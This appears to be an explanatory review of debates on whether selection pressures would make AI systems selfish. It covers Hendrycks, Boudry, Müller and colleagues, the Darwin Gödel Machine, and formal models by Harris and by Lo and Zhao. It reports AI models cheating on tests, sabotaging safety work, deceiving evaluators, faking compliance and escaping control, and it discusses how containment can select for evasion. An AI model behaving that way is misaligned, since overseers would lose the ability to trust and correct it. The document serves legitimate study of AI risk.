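| Inheritance | From one or two parents | Also from rivals, whose ideas companies borrow |
| What decides who reproduces | Survival and mating, with no one in charge | People who have particular aims |

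Mutation illustrates the first row. Cells make roughly one error per 100,000 letters when they copy their DNA, then proofread and repair the copy until at most about one error in ten billion remains. Computers copy files almost perfectly, so new variants of an AI must come mainly from something other than copying errors, and Boudry and Friederich complain that Hendrycks never makes clear what.

The first three rows affect how selection works more than what it favours. When a company copies a rival's trick for keeping users hooked, the trick spreads even though the company acquired it by horizontal transmission, in one large step and on purpose. The last row matters most for predicting selfishness, as Boudry and Friederich recognise. If every new variant arose at random but people chose which to keep, the result would still depend on what those people wanted.

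Critics accuse Hendrycks of changing his definition of natural selection partway through his argument. His first premise uses Lewontin's minimal definition, which also covers selective breeding, such as that of spaniels. His second premise, that natural selection produces selfishness, relies on examples such as lions and cuckoos, which evolved without anyone choosing which animals bred. The second premise doesn't hold for spaniels, so the argument works only if AI evolves without deliberate selection, as lions did.

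Hendrycks anticipated this objection in an appendix, arguing that the distinction between natural and artificial selection is not useful here because people nominally in control often have little choice. A manager who must match a rival's prices will buy the agent that cuts costs, whatever the manager would prefer without that pressure. On this view, nearly all industrial AI development already proceeds by natural selection. This is a good reply to the claim that human involvement is enough to make selection benign. But the manager still selects for something specific, such as low cost or few complaints, and selfish agents won't necessarily provide it.

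### Domestication in a competitive market

Boudry and Friederich therefore think domestication is the better comparison. They expect developers to weed out systems that show signs of deceit or of seeking dominance, as breeders have done with aggressive dogs. Domestication comes in degrees, and most house cats, which roam and choose their own mates, are only partly domesticated. Companies have so far controlled which AI systems they develop and release much more tightly than people control the breeding of cats.

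The comparison also shows why talk of selfish genes adds little here. There are many cocker spaniels because people like them. It is not strictly wrong to say that the dogs' genes trick people into copying them by producing floppy ears, but we already have the explanation. Hendrycks's information-centred definition of selfishness has the same drawback, because it applies to the most obliging chatbot as well as the most dangerous one.

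Boudry and Friederich use the history of two other risky technologies to address the concern that competition could make products less safe, even if every company would prefer safe ones. Airlines compete hard, yet flying has become much safer because passengers avoid dangerous airlines and regulators ground them. The 1988 bombing of a Pan Am flight over Lockerbie exposed security failures that led to costly settlements and helped to bankrupt the company. Nuclear power has also become safer over the decades, although early critics predicted that competition would erode its standards.

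Boudry and Friederich acknowledge that a nuclear reactor can fail in a limited number of ways that engineers understand, while a general-purpose AI can be misused or go wrong in ways nobody has thought of. AI systems are also opaque to their makers. They reply that breeders knew nothing about DNA and still got tame animals, although crops did sometimes turn out badly, as when new varieties of potato proved poisonous. They argue that poor understanding makes selection clumsy but doesn't make it favour selfishness.

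The comparison with airlines is also weaker because the buyer of an AI agent may profit while someone else is harmed. Airline passengers risk their own lives, so their purchases reward safety. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) notes that evolution plausibly gave humans dispositions such as vengefulness and dishonesty because they helped in conflicts with others, and that an AI agent can have such dispositions whatever goal its user gives it. An agent that haggles, bids or litigates could be loyal to its owner while treating everyone else badly. Customers have no reason to select against such agents, so that task is left to regulators and courts.

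Deception is a harder problem for the domestication argument. An AI that understood what people were selecting for might hide its real tendencies in order to be kept. Boudry and Friederich respond that this objection risks being circular, since an AI would already have to be somewhat selfish to want to protect itself. They add that a properly Darwinian version would need each generation to be a little more deceitful than the last without the developers noticing. But ordinary training could produce the first such models without evolution making them selfish, as it did with the Anthropic model that learned to cheat on programming tests and went on to sabotage safety work. Once some models behave like that, testing will select for the ones it fails to catch.

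Boudry and Friederich agree with Hendrycks about one case. If AI systems copied themselves without human permission and competed for computing time and money over many generations, blind selection would probably produce agents that seek dominance and resist being switched off. They call this a grave danger. In *Reply to Boudry*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) agree about the danger but disagree with Boudry over how close it is.

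Even if humans lost control of AI, blind selection would not necessarily take over. Boudry and Friederich point out that a very intelligent AI might plan its own successors, and ask why it would leave them to a process as clumsy as natural selection. This supports their claim that natural selection is becoming less important on Earth, but it should reassure people little, because the AI would design its successors for its own purposes.

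### A company chooses an agent

A hypothetical insurance company can sell its policies through either of two AI agents. The obedient one follows the company's rules, checks with a manager when it is unsure, and earns $100 per customer. The more profitable one rarely checks, sells some people cover they don't need, and earns $110.

Hendrycks would expect the profitable agent to win because, even if this company turns it down, a competitor will buy it and grow faster, and others will copy the competitor. Suppose the profitable agent starts with 1% of the market, and each agent's business grows in proportion to its earnings. The ratio of profitable to obedient agents then rises by 10% each round, and the profitable agent has half the market after about 48 rounds. Regulators would have decades to react if a round took a year, but only four years if it took a month, which is why Hendrycks emphasises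 the speed of AI generations.

Boudry and Friederich would count the penalties a company faces for mistreating its customers. If one customer in twenty wins a complaint, and each successful complaint costs $300 in compensation and fines, the profitable agent loses an average of $15 per customer. It now earns $95, so by the same arithmetic it disappears from the market. Human Progress' *Will Humanity Be Subjugated by Superintelligent AIs?*, a popular version of the domestication argument, similarly predicts that if a chatbot encourages suicide or tells people to leave their spouses, its maker will rush to fix it.

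So both sides could be right, in different markets. The obedient agent wins if the expected cost of misconduct is more than $10 per customer, and loses if it is less. Fines made a similar difference in Pilgrim and colleagues' simulated markets. Neither Hendrycks nor his critics have measured these costs for real AI products, so their work can't show whether selection favours selfish AI today.

The example also shows how the domestication argument can fail while people remain in charge. Suppose a third agent cheats only customers who are unlikely to notice, so that one in fifty wins a complaint instead of one in twenty. Its expected loss is $6, so it earns $104, more than the obedient agent. The fines that removed the clumsy cheat therefore end up selecting for careful cheating. Regulators could raise the fines, but better detection would help more because it removes the advantage of being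 careful.

None of these agents needs to care about its own survival. The careful cheat is selfish in Hendrycks's sense because it spreads at people's expense, but in the ordinary sense the company is the selfish one. Boudry and Friederich could class it with fighting dogs, which are domesticated animals bred for a bad purpose. An agent that resists its owner would need a different explanation. The firm that sells the agents might design them to be hard to replace, because it earns more when customers can't leave. The firm would then have chosen the agent's persistence as a product feature, and the insurance company would still find the agent difficult to switch off.

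### Selection among firms and governments

Even if domestication worked perfectly and every AI agent did exactly what its owner asked, competition could still reduce human control, because it also acts on the owners. Looking at organisations instead of agents can thus lead to the same conclusion as Ramsey and Tao's 2026 paper, *Selfishness Is Not the Reason Evolutionary AI Is Dangerous*.

Jan Kulveit and colleagues make a version of this argument in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025). They argue that economies and governments serve people reasonably well partly because they cannot run without people. Companies need workers and customers, and states need taxpayers, officials and soldiers. A government that mistreats them too badly may face strikes, lost revenue or a mutiny. People also have influence through voting and choosing what to buy, but much of their influence comes from being needed.

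AI could gradually remove that need without deceiving anyone. A company that lets AI approve its orders overnight will beat one that waits until morning for a manager, so others will follow, and the managers who remain will have less to decide. If a state gets most of its revenue from automated industries, it has less reason to keep its citizens healthy, educated or content. Something like this already happens in some countries that depend on oil revenue. Kulveit and colleagues add that losing human influence in one area can speed up its loss in another, since companies that no longer depend on workers can use their wealth to influence laws and culture.

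Hendrycks had described the first part of this process when he said that a company refusing to automate would be like a clothing firm insisting on manual looms. His critics' objections do not apply to it. If anything, obedient agents make the problem worse, because companies hand over work more readily to a system they can trust. *Instrumental succession* likewise treats the danger as a gradual transfer of agency to AI, and warns against assuming that advanced systems will behave like living things.

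By Godfrey-Smith's standards, selection among institutions is even less Darwinian than selection among AI models. There are only about 200 countries, few disappear in a given decade, and hardly any produce new ones. Such a process could never build something as intricate as an eye, but it doesn't have to here, because every manager and minister can see the advantage of relying less on people and copy the practice from a competitor within months.

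A more serious objection is that people own the companies and can change the laws. Shareholders could take their profits from automated firms, and voters could tax those profits and share them out. That would keep people comfortable and, in a democracy, might also keep them in charge. But it depends on governments still answering to voters when they no longer need those voters as workers and soldiers. It also depends on no country gaining so much from dropping these protections that its rivals feel forced to do the same. Training a kinder model would not secure either condition, but laws requiring a human decision in certain places might, if enough countries adopted them together.

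## Could AI evolution slip out of human hands?

The comparison with domestication is reassuring only while people decide which AI systems to copy. In April 2026, Viktor Müller, Luc Steels and Eörs Szathmáry argued in *Evolvable AI*, a paper in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* (PNAS), that people could soon lose that control. Müller studies how viruses evolve, Steels founded an AI laboratory in Brussels, and Szathmáry is a theoretical biologist. The paper led to a dispute with Maarten Boudry, lasting into the summer, about how close this loss of control is.

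### Breeders and ecosystems

In the breeder scenario, people decide what counts as success and which variants reproduce. The Brighter Side of News' *Evolvable AI could push technology into a new phase of evolution*, an account of the paper, lists several existing examples. In each, a person chose how to score the variants. Promptbreeder and EvoPrompt write many versions of a prompt, score the answers they produce, and build the next round from the best versions. AutoML-Zero started from basic mathematical operations and evolved short programs that rediscovered core ideas of machine learning.

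In the ecosystem scenario, nobody chooses which variants spread. Variants spread by getting hold of memory, processing time, money or users, so selection favours anything that helps them get these, including theft and evading restrictions. One of Müller and colleagues' main examples is Tierra, a computer world that the biologist Tom Ray built more than thirty years ago, in which programs that copied themselves competed for memory and processor time. Parasites soon evolved that used their neighbours' copying instructions instead of carrying their own. Müller and colleagues conclude that in open environments selfish replication "reliably gives rise to cheating, parasitism, deception, and manipulation".

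They do not say that AI has reached this stage. Self-improving systems still run mostly in sandboxes (closed computing environments), and people oversee them.

### A faster kind of evolution

Müller and colleagues expect AI to evolve much faster than organisms, partly because it can inherit acquired traits, as when a new agent starts with an older one's memory files. AI lineages can also exchange ready-made parts. Suppose two useful changes each arise once in a million copies. In a population that reproduces only by copying, a lineage with the first change must make about a million more copies before it is likely to gain the second. Bacteria can avoid this wait by picking up resistance genes from unrelated bacteria, and AI developers can avoid it by merging two models or borrowing code. According to The Brighter Side of News, Müller's team thinks a language model could even work out which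 abilities would help it survive and then search public code libraries for them. The team compares this to cancer, which uses developmental programs already in the body's genome.

These shortcuts affect how much time people would have to react. Boudry thinks a desire for self-preservation or dominance would have to be programmed or else "arise from thousands of generations of blind selection". In *What Does AI Want?*, Boudry speaks of millions of rounds. If a population copied itself every hour, a thousand generations would take six weeks and a million would take 114 years. Nobody knows which figure is closer, and directed changes would reduce either. But directed changes would speed up adaptation to whatever selection favoured, so they would help a careful breeder just as much.

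### Could a simple AI be dangerous?

Müller and colleagues think the ability to evolve may be a more important threshold than human-level intelligence. The rabies virus has no brain, yet it changes mammals' behaviour in ways that help it spread. Cyanobacteria, the microbes that filled the atmosphere with oxygen, made much of the Earth hostile to earlier forms of life without intending to. The HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research adds that AI and people use some of the same resources, so an efficient replicator would eventually divert some that people need to survive.

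These examples show that a replicator can do enormous damage without being clever, but not that a simple program could become such a replicator. Computer worms spread well but rarely evolve, because random changes usually break ordinary software. Language models may remove this obstacle, since they can rewrite a program without breaking it. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) describes earlier research that used them as "intelligent mutation operators" for this reason.

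An AI would also need considerable skill to spread across computers that people were defending. It could therefore be dangerous with general ability well below a human's, but it would probably need close to expert skill in programming and computer security. The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 already had much of that skill.

### Are many users breeders or an ecosystem?

Boudry replied to the paper in a Quillette essay, *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (May 2026), and then in a short commentary in PNAS. One dispute concerns open-weight models, which anyone can download, copy and alter. Müller and colleagues say that when users, hobbyists and competitors all influence which versions spread, the result "looks less like husbandry and more like ecology". A developer might select for docility, but a social media platform might then select for engagement, and criminals for skill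 at attacking computers.

Boudry answers that breeding is still breeding when many people do it. Thousands of farmers and owners produced medieval crops and dog breeds without a central programme, and often without any plan. He adds that people who want different things will shape AI in different ways, which makes it less likely that all of it will become power-seeking. If an AI spreads because it is addictive, he would blame the people selling it, as we blame tobacco companies for cigarettes.

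The number of people doing the selecting matters less than whether an AI has to please any of them to spread. Farmers spread wheat because they wanted it, but barnyard grass spread in rice paddies because farmers couldn't recognise it. By pulling up the plants that looked like weeds, they unintentionally selected, over centuries, for barnyard grass that looked like rice. Boudry's argument applies to AI systems that people choose, as they chose wheat. But when people are only trying to remove a program, such as one that posts spam, their efforts favour the versions they fail to recognise. An open-weight ecosystem could contain both systems that people choose and programs that survive because people fail to recognise them.

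### Does containment select for evasion?

Müller and colleagues argue that any attempt to control evolving AI that sometimes fails will favour the systems that can get around it, just as antibiotics promote resistance. They therefore want human control over AI reproduction to be complete.

Boudry accepts the logic. He even thinks that feral AI will plausibly appear one day, through accident or malice, and would be very hard to stamp out. But he expects an arms race rather than a catastrophe. Computer viruses and antivirus software have been adapting to each other for decades without either side winning permanently, and obedient AI could help hunt down feral AI.

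Pest control offers some support for his view. *Evolutionary biology and genetic techniques for insect control* treats resistance to every method as inevitable, but recommends combining methods to slow it. If one insect in a million survives one treatment, and one in a million survives another that works in an unrelated way, only one in a trillion will survive both. The calculation fails if a single trait defeats both treatments. Similarly, an AI with a general skill for finding security flaws might use it against both a firewall and the software monitoring the AI.

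Boudry also notes that parasites rarely wipe out their hosts. This is only partly reassuring, because most parasites need living hosts, while feral AI might need only electricity and computers. Some parasites are also exceptions, such as a fungus that people spread around the world and that has helped wipe out dozens of amphibian species. Boudry mentions another exception, the large Ice Age animals that humans hunted to extinction, but replies that feral AI would have to compete with domesticated AI, not just with slower, less intelligent creatures. His case therefore depends on the defenders having AI at least roughly as capable as the attackers'.

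The comparison with antibiotics also holds only for a population that keeps reproducing. Shutting down a single escaped agent that has left no copies doesn't select for anything.

### Does breeding for intelligence weaken control?

People have mostly bred animals for traits such as richer milk or a different coat, which don't help the animals escape. AI companies select for cognitive ability, and Müller and colleagues argue that this closes "the very gap that enables human control". Boudry replies that programmers have improved chess programs for decades, until the programs could beat any grandmaster, without making them harder to control.

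Boudry is mostly discussing motives here, while Müller and colleagues are discussing abilities. A cleverer dog may be no keener to leave the garden than its parents were, but it is more likely to work out how to open the gate. Chess programs are a special case because skill at chess is useless for anything else. But programming skill also helps a system get around software restrictions, so selecting for it weakens one barrier to escape even if the system has no motive to escape.

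In their July reply, Müller and colleagues added that breeders will have to judge complex AI by its behaviour, which makes rare disasters hard to detect. If a model fails catastrophically in one task out of a million, a test of 10,000 tasks has only about a 1% chance of revealing the problem, but users who then give the model 100 million tasks should expect about 100 catastrophes. Boudry answers, as he and Friederich had before, that breeders managed without knowing any genetics. But a dangerous dog can hurt only the people near it, whereas all copies of a model share its flaws, so an attacker who finds a flaw can exploit it in every copy.

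### Is deception an evolved trait?

The PNAS paper said that AI models already show skill at deception and have hidden triggers for bad behaviour that survive safety training. Both make it harder for people to tell which systems are safe to keep. Boudry, like Drexler, thinks what looks like deception mostly comes from models imitating human writing. He sees no sign that deceptive agents are outcompeting honest ones over many generations, which would have to happen for deception to be an evolved trait. He says the opposite happens at present, because developers retrain models that behave deceptively.

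Boudry later added that real deception requires having something to gain. A moth whose wings mislead predators doesn't know it is doing so, but the genes for those wings spread if the trick works. He says nothing comparable happens to a language model once people are using it, because its future copies do not depend on whether it deceives anyone.

Müller and colleagues reply that deception gives AI leverage over people whether the deception evolved or came from training, and that an AI could use this leverage to gain the ability to reproduce with variation. They are right that deception isn't harmless just because it came from training. Nobody has shown that it is a product of blind selection, as Boudry points out, but he goes too far when he says that success at deception has no effect on which models spread. If one version exaggerates how much of a task it has finished and customers believe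 it, they will use that version more, and its developer will have a reason to build the next model on it. A deceptive version can therefore have more successors, even though the model gains nothing in any single conversation.

### The "Wuhan moment"

In a passage on self-replication and uncontrolled evolution, the PNAS paper asked whether AI was approaching "a kind of Wuhan moment with worldwide repercussions". Boudry objected that the virus behind COVID-19 came from a lineage that had evolved in wild animals for a very long time, while people have always controlled AI. Müller and colleagues replied that he had misunderstood their point, which was that scientists already knew how new animal diseases could reach people and that stricter rules could have limited the danger. Boudry doubts this too, because many epidemiologists had expected the next pandemic to be influenza.

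The authors present the comparison as a plea for preparation, not as evidence that uncontrolled evolution is near. But Boudry's objection also has a gap. A virus had to evolve its ability to spread, while an AI could acquire the ability to copy itself through ordinary training and start evolving only after it escaped. The July reply makes this argument and cites tests in which AI systems copied themselves.

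### Who controls the Darwin Gödel Machine?

Both sides also cite the same piece of software. In 2003 the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed the Gödel machine, a program that would rewrite its own code whenever it could prove that the change would help. Nobody could make that practical, since such proofs are extremely hard to find. *Darwin Godel Machine* (2025) replaces the proofs with tests. The system keeps an archive of coding agents and repeats four steps:

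1. It selects a parent from the archive.
2. The parent uses a language model to alter its own code, producing a new agent.
3. The new agent attempts a set of programming tasks.
4. The system adds the agent to the archive if it works well enough, and otherwise discards it.

The archive lets the system return to an agent that once looked unpromising, rather than always building on the current best. In the experiments, performance on SWE-bench, a collection of real software bugs, rose from 20% to 50%.

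Müller and colleagues see this as a step towards an ecosystem, because the search is open-ended and the agents improve the same skill they use to alter themselves. Boudry sees it as breeding, because humans chose the tests that determine which agents reproduce. The design fits Boudry's view better, because the researchers wrote the rule the software uses to select each parent, and the agents cannot change that rule or the way the archive works.

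The researchers left changes to that part for future work. Some other systems can alter more of themselves. According to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent*, Gödel Agent and Hyperagents can edit the procedure they use to modify themselves. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes a successor to the Darwin Gödel Machine, the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which guides its search by how productive an agent's whole line of descendants is. People designed that measure too, but people who write a test don't fully control what passes it. Researchers who evolve software have often found programs that exploit scoring bugs instead of doing the task.

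Rana and Singh ask, "Can this system become a lineage?", which is a more useful test than whether it belongs to the breeder or the ecosystem scenario. They look for five properties: the ability to make new copies unaided, a way to pass on changes, a source of variation, selection pressure, and access to outside computers or institutions. The Darwin Gödel Machine creates altered agents, passes on their code and selects among them, but only inside an experiment that people can stop. If a similar system could rent its own servers, it would be much closer to what Müller and colleagues fear, even with otherwise identical code.

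### Who is the breeder when AI builds AI?

AI companies increasingly use their models to develop the next ones. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, a report from June 2026, describes this in unusual detail. Press coverage of the report said that Anthropic's model Claude writes 80% of the company's code (The Next Web, *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*) or over 90% (The Decoder, *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code*).

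These percentages measure who writes the code, not who controls reproduction. A dog breeder controls reproduction by choosing which puppies will have litters, even though he doesn't write their genes. The amount of code also doesn't show how much more the company achieves. The State of AI reports that when Anthropic polled 130 research staff, their median estimate was that they produced about four times as much with its Mythos Preview model as without AI.

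Another Anthropic measurement bears more directly on control. It compared Claude's choice of next step with a human researcher's at difficult moments in real research sessions. The Next Web reports that Claude matched the human's judgement 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026. The comparison covers only single steps, and The State of AI notes that, according to the report, Claude still falls short at choosing goals.

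Anthropic says people still set the direction, which it puts at a "single-digit fraction" of the work in a passage that the link blog skybrian quotes. That can be enough to keep control, since a breeder may spend only an afternoon a year choosing which animals to mate. But none of the published figures show how many of the tests for new models AI writes, how often people overrule its recommendations, or who decides which version the next one is built from. That information would show much more clearly whether humans still control the selection.

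Anthropic describes three possible futures, according to The Decoder. Progress could stall, people could keep control of the direction while AI does most of the work, or AI could improve itself without human involvement. The company believes it is on the second path, but says that human review of code has already become a bottleneck. That gives it a reason to let AI do more of the reviewing. People could then still make the final decision about each model but rely on other models for nearly everything they know about it.

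If they gave up that decision too, AI might plan its own successors, as in the scenario Boudry and Friederich described. A fault in one generation's goals could then affect every later model.

### Would AI be a major transition in evolution?

In 1995, Szathmáry and John Maynard Smith introduced the idea of major transitions, which they defined as changes in how living things store and transmit information. In many of these transitions, things that had reproduced independently became able to reproduce only as parts of a larger whole, as when genes joined to form chromosomes. *A reassessment of the “hard-steps” model for the evolution of intelligent life* recounts a common criticism that their list of eight transitions mixed different kinds of event. Human language, for example, changed how information spreads but didn't turn people into parts of a single organism. AI could likewise meet one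 of these criteria but not the other.

Müller and colleagues see early signs of a transition in AI's growing complexity, its new forms of inheritance and its cooperating agents. But The Brighter Side of News reports that they name two thresholds AI has not crossed. People still provide its power and repairs, and companies' deployment rules still limit its evolution. In Open Forum's *The evolution of AI* (2026), the evolutionary biologist Rob Brooks points out that similar trends occur in ordinary evolution, on a smaller scale. He thinks a new realm of intelligent life would count as a major transition, and so would a lasting partnership between humans and machines that produced a new kind of individual.

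In *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI* (2023), the evolutionary biologist Paul Rainey works out how such a partnership might begin. He starts from the fact that outside conditions can make a group evolve as a unit before its members have any tendency to cooperate. He illustrates this with an experiment on two strains of bacteria, one glowing red and the other green, which look yellow when mixed equally. Researchers grew them together in 60 small wells. Every 48 hours they kept the 30 communities closest to yellow and used each to start two new ones. Both strains were still present after 35 rounds. When the researchers chose communities at random instead, the faster-growing green strain took over every time.

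Rainey suggests that laws or customs could do for people and AI what the researchers did for the bacteria. For example, every child might have to receive an AI device containing a copy of what the parents' devices had learned. Each person and device would form a pair that differed from other pairs and passed on its traits, so natural selection could act on the pairs. Over time, people might become unable to manage without the device. Rainey calls such transitions "imminently realizable".

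The timing makes that doubtful. Selection would require differences between families' AIs to last for generations and to affect how many children people had. A human generation lasts 25 years or more, but a device's software may change every few months, usually through updates that a few companies send to everyone. By the time a child became a parent, little might remain of what made the family's AI distinctive.

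Another example, in Rainey's *Autogenic transitions in individuality* (2026), avoids this problem. Businesses compete, but they don't normally have offspring. If a company stored its routines, knowledge and training methods in a portable AI system, its owners could copy the system to a new site, hire new people and create a second company much like the first. Competition could then favour whichever combination of business and AI produced the most copies, and those businesses might keep the workers who best followed the AI's instructions. No human generation would have to pass, and the combination wouldn't need a mind of its own. *From evolutionary individuality to cognitive integration* argues that something can be a unit of selection without thinking as a unit.

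Rainey and Michael Hochberg set out the general idea in *Could humans and AI become a new evolutionary individual?* (2025). In the 2026 paper, Rainey warns that parts of a new individual usually lose much of their independence. Mitochondria, which supply our cells with energy, descend from free-living bacteria that lost most of their genes and came under the control of the cell's nucleus. Nothing in evolutionary theory guarantees that humans would have the controlling role, as the nucleus does, just because they built the AI. According to a press release on the science news service idw, the outcome will depend less on the technology than on how societies, governments and institutions shape the relationship. Stopping AI from copying itself would not be enough, because people do the copying in Rainey's examples.

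## What do mathematical models and experiments on evolving AI show?

Suppose 10% of the AI agents in use are of a new type, and each new agent leaves 20% more copies per generation than an old one. The ratio of new agents to old ones starts at one to nine and grows by a factor of 1.2 every generation. After 10 generations the new type makes up about 41% of the population, and after 20 about 81%. If it started as one agent in 10,000, it would take about 50 generations to reach half.

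This arithmetic applies to any trait, good or bad. To find out which traits would spread among AI systems, researchers have to add assumptions about who does the copying and how the copies change, or set up a population and observe it.

### The Price equation and Fisher's theorem

George Price's equation, which Hendrycks used to support his argument about selfish AI, splits the change in a trait's average into an effect of selection, Cov(*w*, *z*) / *W*, and an effect of changes during copying. The number of copies an agent leaves is *w*, the average of *w* is *W*, and *z* is the agent's value for the trait. The covariance, Cov(*w*, *z*), measures how closely having the trait goes with leaving more copies. In this example, *z* is 1 for agents of the new type, which make up 10% of the population and leave 1.2 copies each, and 0 for the others, which leave 1 copy each. The average of *z* is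 therefore the new type's share of the population. *W* is 1.02 and the covariance is 0.018, so selection raises that share by 0.018 / 1.02, or about 0.0176. If every copy has the same type as its original, the copying effect is zero and the share goes from 10% to about 11.8% in one generation.

The biologist Ronald Fisher had published a related result in 1930, which he called the fundamental theorem of natural selection. If copies are exact and the trait in question is fitness itself, the Price equation becomes

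Δ*W* = Var(*w*) / *W*

The variance, Var(*w*), measures how much agents differ in the number of copies they leave. It can't be negative, so average fitness never falls. In the example, average fitness rises from 1.02 to about 1.024 in one generation and keeps rising until the old type is gone and all agents leave the same number of copies.

Copies of AI systems are often inexact because people or other AI systems alter them. If more than one in six of the new agents' copies lost the advantage, the new type would dwindle even though it left more copies. Similarly, a design that leaves three copies, half of them broken, will lose to a design that leaves two copies, nine tenths of which work. Biologists call this "survival of the flattest", because a design on a broad, flat peak of fitness can change a little without losing much fitness. Experiments on viruses have confirmed the effect, as Kenneth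 Harris recounts in *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*.

Alterations can also speed up adaptation, if whoever makes them knows what to improve. Lo and Zhao compared Darwinian, Lamarckian and agent-directed evolution by simulating a population whose environment suddenly changed, when only one individual in 10,000 was already suited to the new conditions. With natural selection alone, the population took about 145 generations to recover 99% of its lost growth rate. It took 22 when individuals also learned, closing a tenth of the remaining gap each generation, and passed on what they had learned. It took about six when each agent also tried out one altered version of itself per generation. The proof of this ranking applies to this example only if learning closes at least about 8% of the gap per generation, and it assumes that learning moves in the right direction.

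### AI that designs its own successors

Tyler Cowen asked in 2023 for a formal model of AI evolution. Harris, of University College London, published one in April 2026. In it, AI systems write their own successors while people decide how much computing power each system gets.

Models of biological evolution often assume that mutations are small and reversible, so a population wanders among similar designs and eventually settles into a balance. Harris thinks this does not suit AI that might redesign itself completely in one generation. The number of possible programs that fit in a terabyte of memory has about 2.4 trillion digits, so a lineage would practically never return to an earlier design. He therefore arranges the possible programs in a tree, which starts from one program and branches wherever a program could produce different successors. If program *n* is a possible successor of program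 *m*, then

*y*(*n*, *t* + 1) = *Q*(*n*, *m*) × *f*(*m*) × *y*(*m*, *t*)

Here *y*(*m*, *t*) is the amount of program *m* in generation *t*. Its fitness, *f*(*m*), is the amount of computing power people give to its successors. *Q*(*n*, *m*) is the probability that *m* designs *n*. People control *f*, but *Q* depends only on what the program does when it runs.

A program can do well now and still design poor successors. Harris measures long-term success with a "lineage exponent", the average factor by which a program's line of descendants grows per generation. More exactly, if *Z*(*s*) is the total amount of descendants after *s* generations, the exponent is the value that *Z*(*s*)<sup>1/*s*</sup> approaches as *s* increases. Suppose one program leaves three successors, but they and their descendants leave only 1.1 each on average. Another leaves one successor, but it and its descendants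 leave 1.3 each on average. The second family is smaller for seven generations and larger from the eighth onwards, so developers who tested only the current programs would have chosen the one with less long-term success.

Fisher's theorem does not hold in this model. If each program designs only one successor, slightly worse than itself, people have nothing to choose between, and fitness can fall to zero. Harris notes that a capable AI might design a worse successor because a temporary loss could be a necessary step towards a better design.

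He proves that fitness will rise under a condition he calls η-locking. Every program must have at least a fixed chance, η, of producing a "locked" copy, which has the same fitness as the original and produces only copies of itself. A run of bad designs then can't destroy a good one, though a better design can still displace it. The archive in the Darwin Gödel Machine does something similar, as do companies that keep an old model available after releasing a new one. If fitness has an upper limit, the average approaches the highest value within reach, and locked copies, which design nothing new, eventually make up almost the whole population. If fitness has no upper limit, the guarantee fails, and programs with no fitness at all can repeatedly make up a large part of the population.

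High fitness helps people only if they reward the right things. Harris considers a case in which real ability and deception of evaluators both add to a program's fitness and evolve independently. Given locking and an upper limit, both contributions rise to their maximum. If ability can contribute at most 10 points and deception at most 3, the population ends up near 13 points, with programs as capable and as deceptive as possible. Harris therefore suggests basing reproduction on objective, automatic tests, which would remove the reward for deceiving human judges, although programs might still exploit flaws in the tests.

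The result about deception assumes that learning to fool evaluators does not reduce real ability. If it did, selection would favour whichever mixture of ability and deception scored best, and that might be an honest program. The model also leaves out merging, borrowed code and communication between AI systems, all of which already happen. Regardless of these details, when people use a score to decide which systems to copy, anything that raises the score tends to spread, whether or not they meant to reward it.

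### When would selection favour AI that helps people?

In Harris's model, people decide how much every AI reproduces. Lo and Zhao (2026), in *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, study what happens when that control is imperfect or ends. In their model, each copy of an AI either uses a fraction *c* of its resources to provide a service to people or uses everything to make more copies. Lo and Zhao call providing the service aligned behaviour, whatever the AI's motives. Copies in the same lineage share weights and infrastructure, so a single failure can disable them all. People can restore copies after a failure and reward them at other times. They direct this help to aligned copies with accuracy *s*, where 1 means they make no mistakes and 0.5 means they do no better than chance.

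Aligned behaviour spreads only if people help aligned AI more than other AI. If an AI makes people richer and they build more data centres for every AI, its rivals gain just as much without having helped. Selection makes every copy aligned if the reward for serving people is large enough to make up for what a copy gives up to do so, after allowing for rewards that go to the wrong copies. For example, if a copy gives up 10% of what it normally earns and people direct rewards with 80% accuracy, the reward has to be at least about 17% of normal earnings.

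Aligned behaviour can also spread when it doesn't pay in normal times, because it works as insurance. If people restore only aligned copies, a lineage with none will die out at the first failure, however fast it was growing. Let *p* be the chance of a failure in each AI generation, and *h* the AI's ability to restore itself divided by people's ability to restore it. If people offer no other rewards, the aligned share that gives a lineage the fastest long-run growth is

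*p* / *c* − (1 − *p*) × (1 − *s* + *h*) / (2*s* − 1)

or zero if this is negative, and one if it is greater than one. The formula applies when people do better than a coin toss.

With a 2% chance of failure, a cost of 10%, perfect accuracy and an AI that can't restore itself, the share of aligned copies is 20%. The other 80% would do nothing for people, even under these favourable conditions. If accuracy falls below about 86%, selection favours no aligned copies. The same happens with perfect accuracy once the AI can do about a fifth as much to restore itself as people can.

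The insurance effect could weaken over time if an AI lineage put resources into repairing itself, or grew so large that people could restore only a small part of it. It could also weaken if people stopped trying to tell helpful AI from the rest, since doing so takes effort and they benefit even when someone else does it.

A limited amount of aligned behaviour may also not be enough to save the human population. Lo and Zhao simulated a case in which AI could restore itself and grow without people, while a larger human population could do more to restore AI. Two runs began identically, but the AI suffered five failures during the first human generation in one run and one in the other. The five failures slowed the AI's growth, which gave people time to become numerous enough for selection to favour AI that helped them. In the other run, the human population declined towards zero. Across 1,000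 random sequences of failures, people reached safety within ten human generations 52% of the time. But under the model's assumptions, an AI that depended entirely on people for repairs could not drive them to extinction, because its own numbers would collapse as theirs fell.

Lo and Zhao also consider the period when people can still punish AI they judge to be selfish, by letting it make fewer copies. The table shows how many copies each of four types of AI would leave, relative to an unpunished selfish AI. The figures are for a case where complying reduces an AI's copies by 10%, faking compliance by 15% and escaping human control by 20%, and where evaluators are wrong one time in ten.

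| Type of AI | 10% penalty | 30% penalty | 90% penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Openly selfish | 0.91 | 0.73 | 0.19 |
| Genuinely compliant | 0.89 | 0.87 | 0.82 |
| Fakes compliance | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| Escapes control | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |

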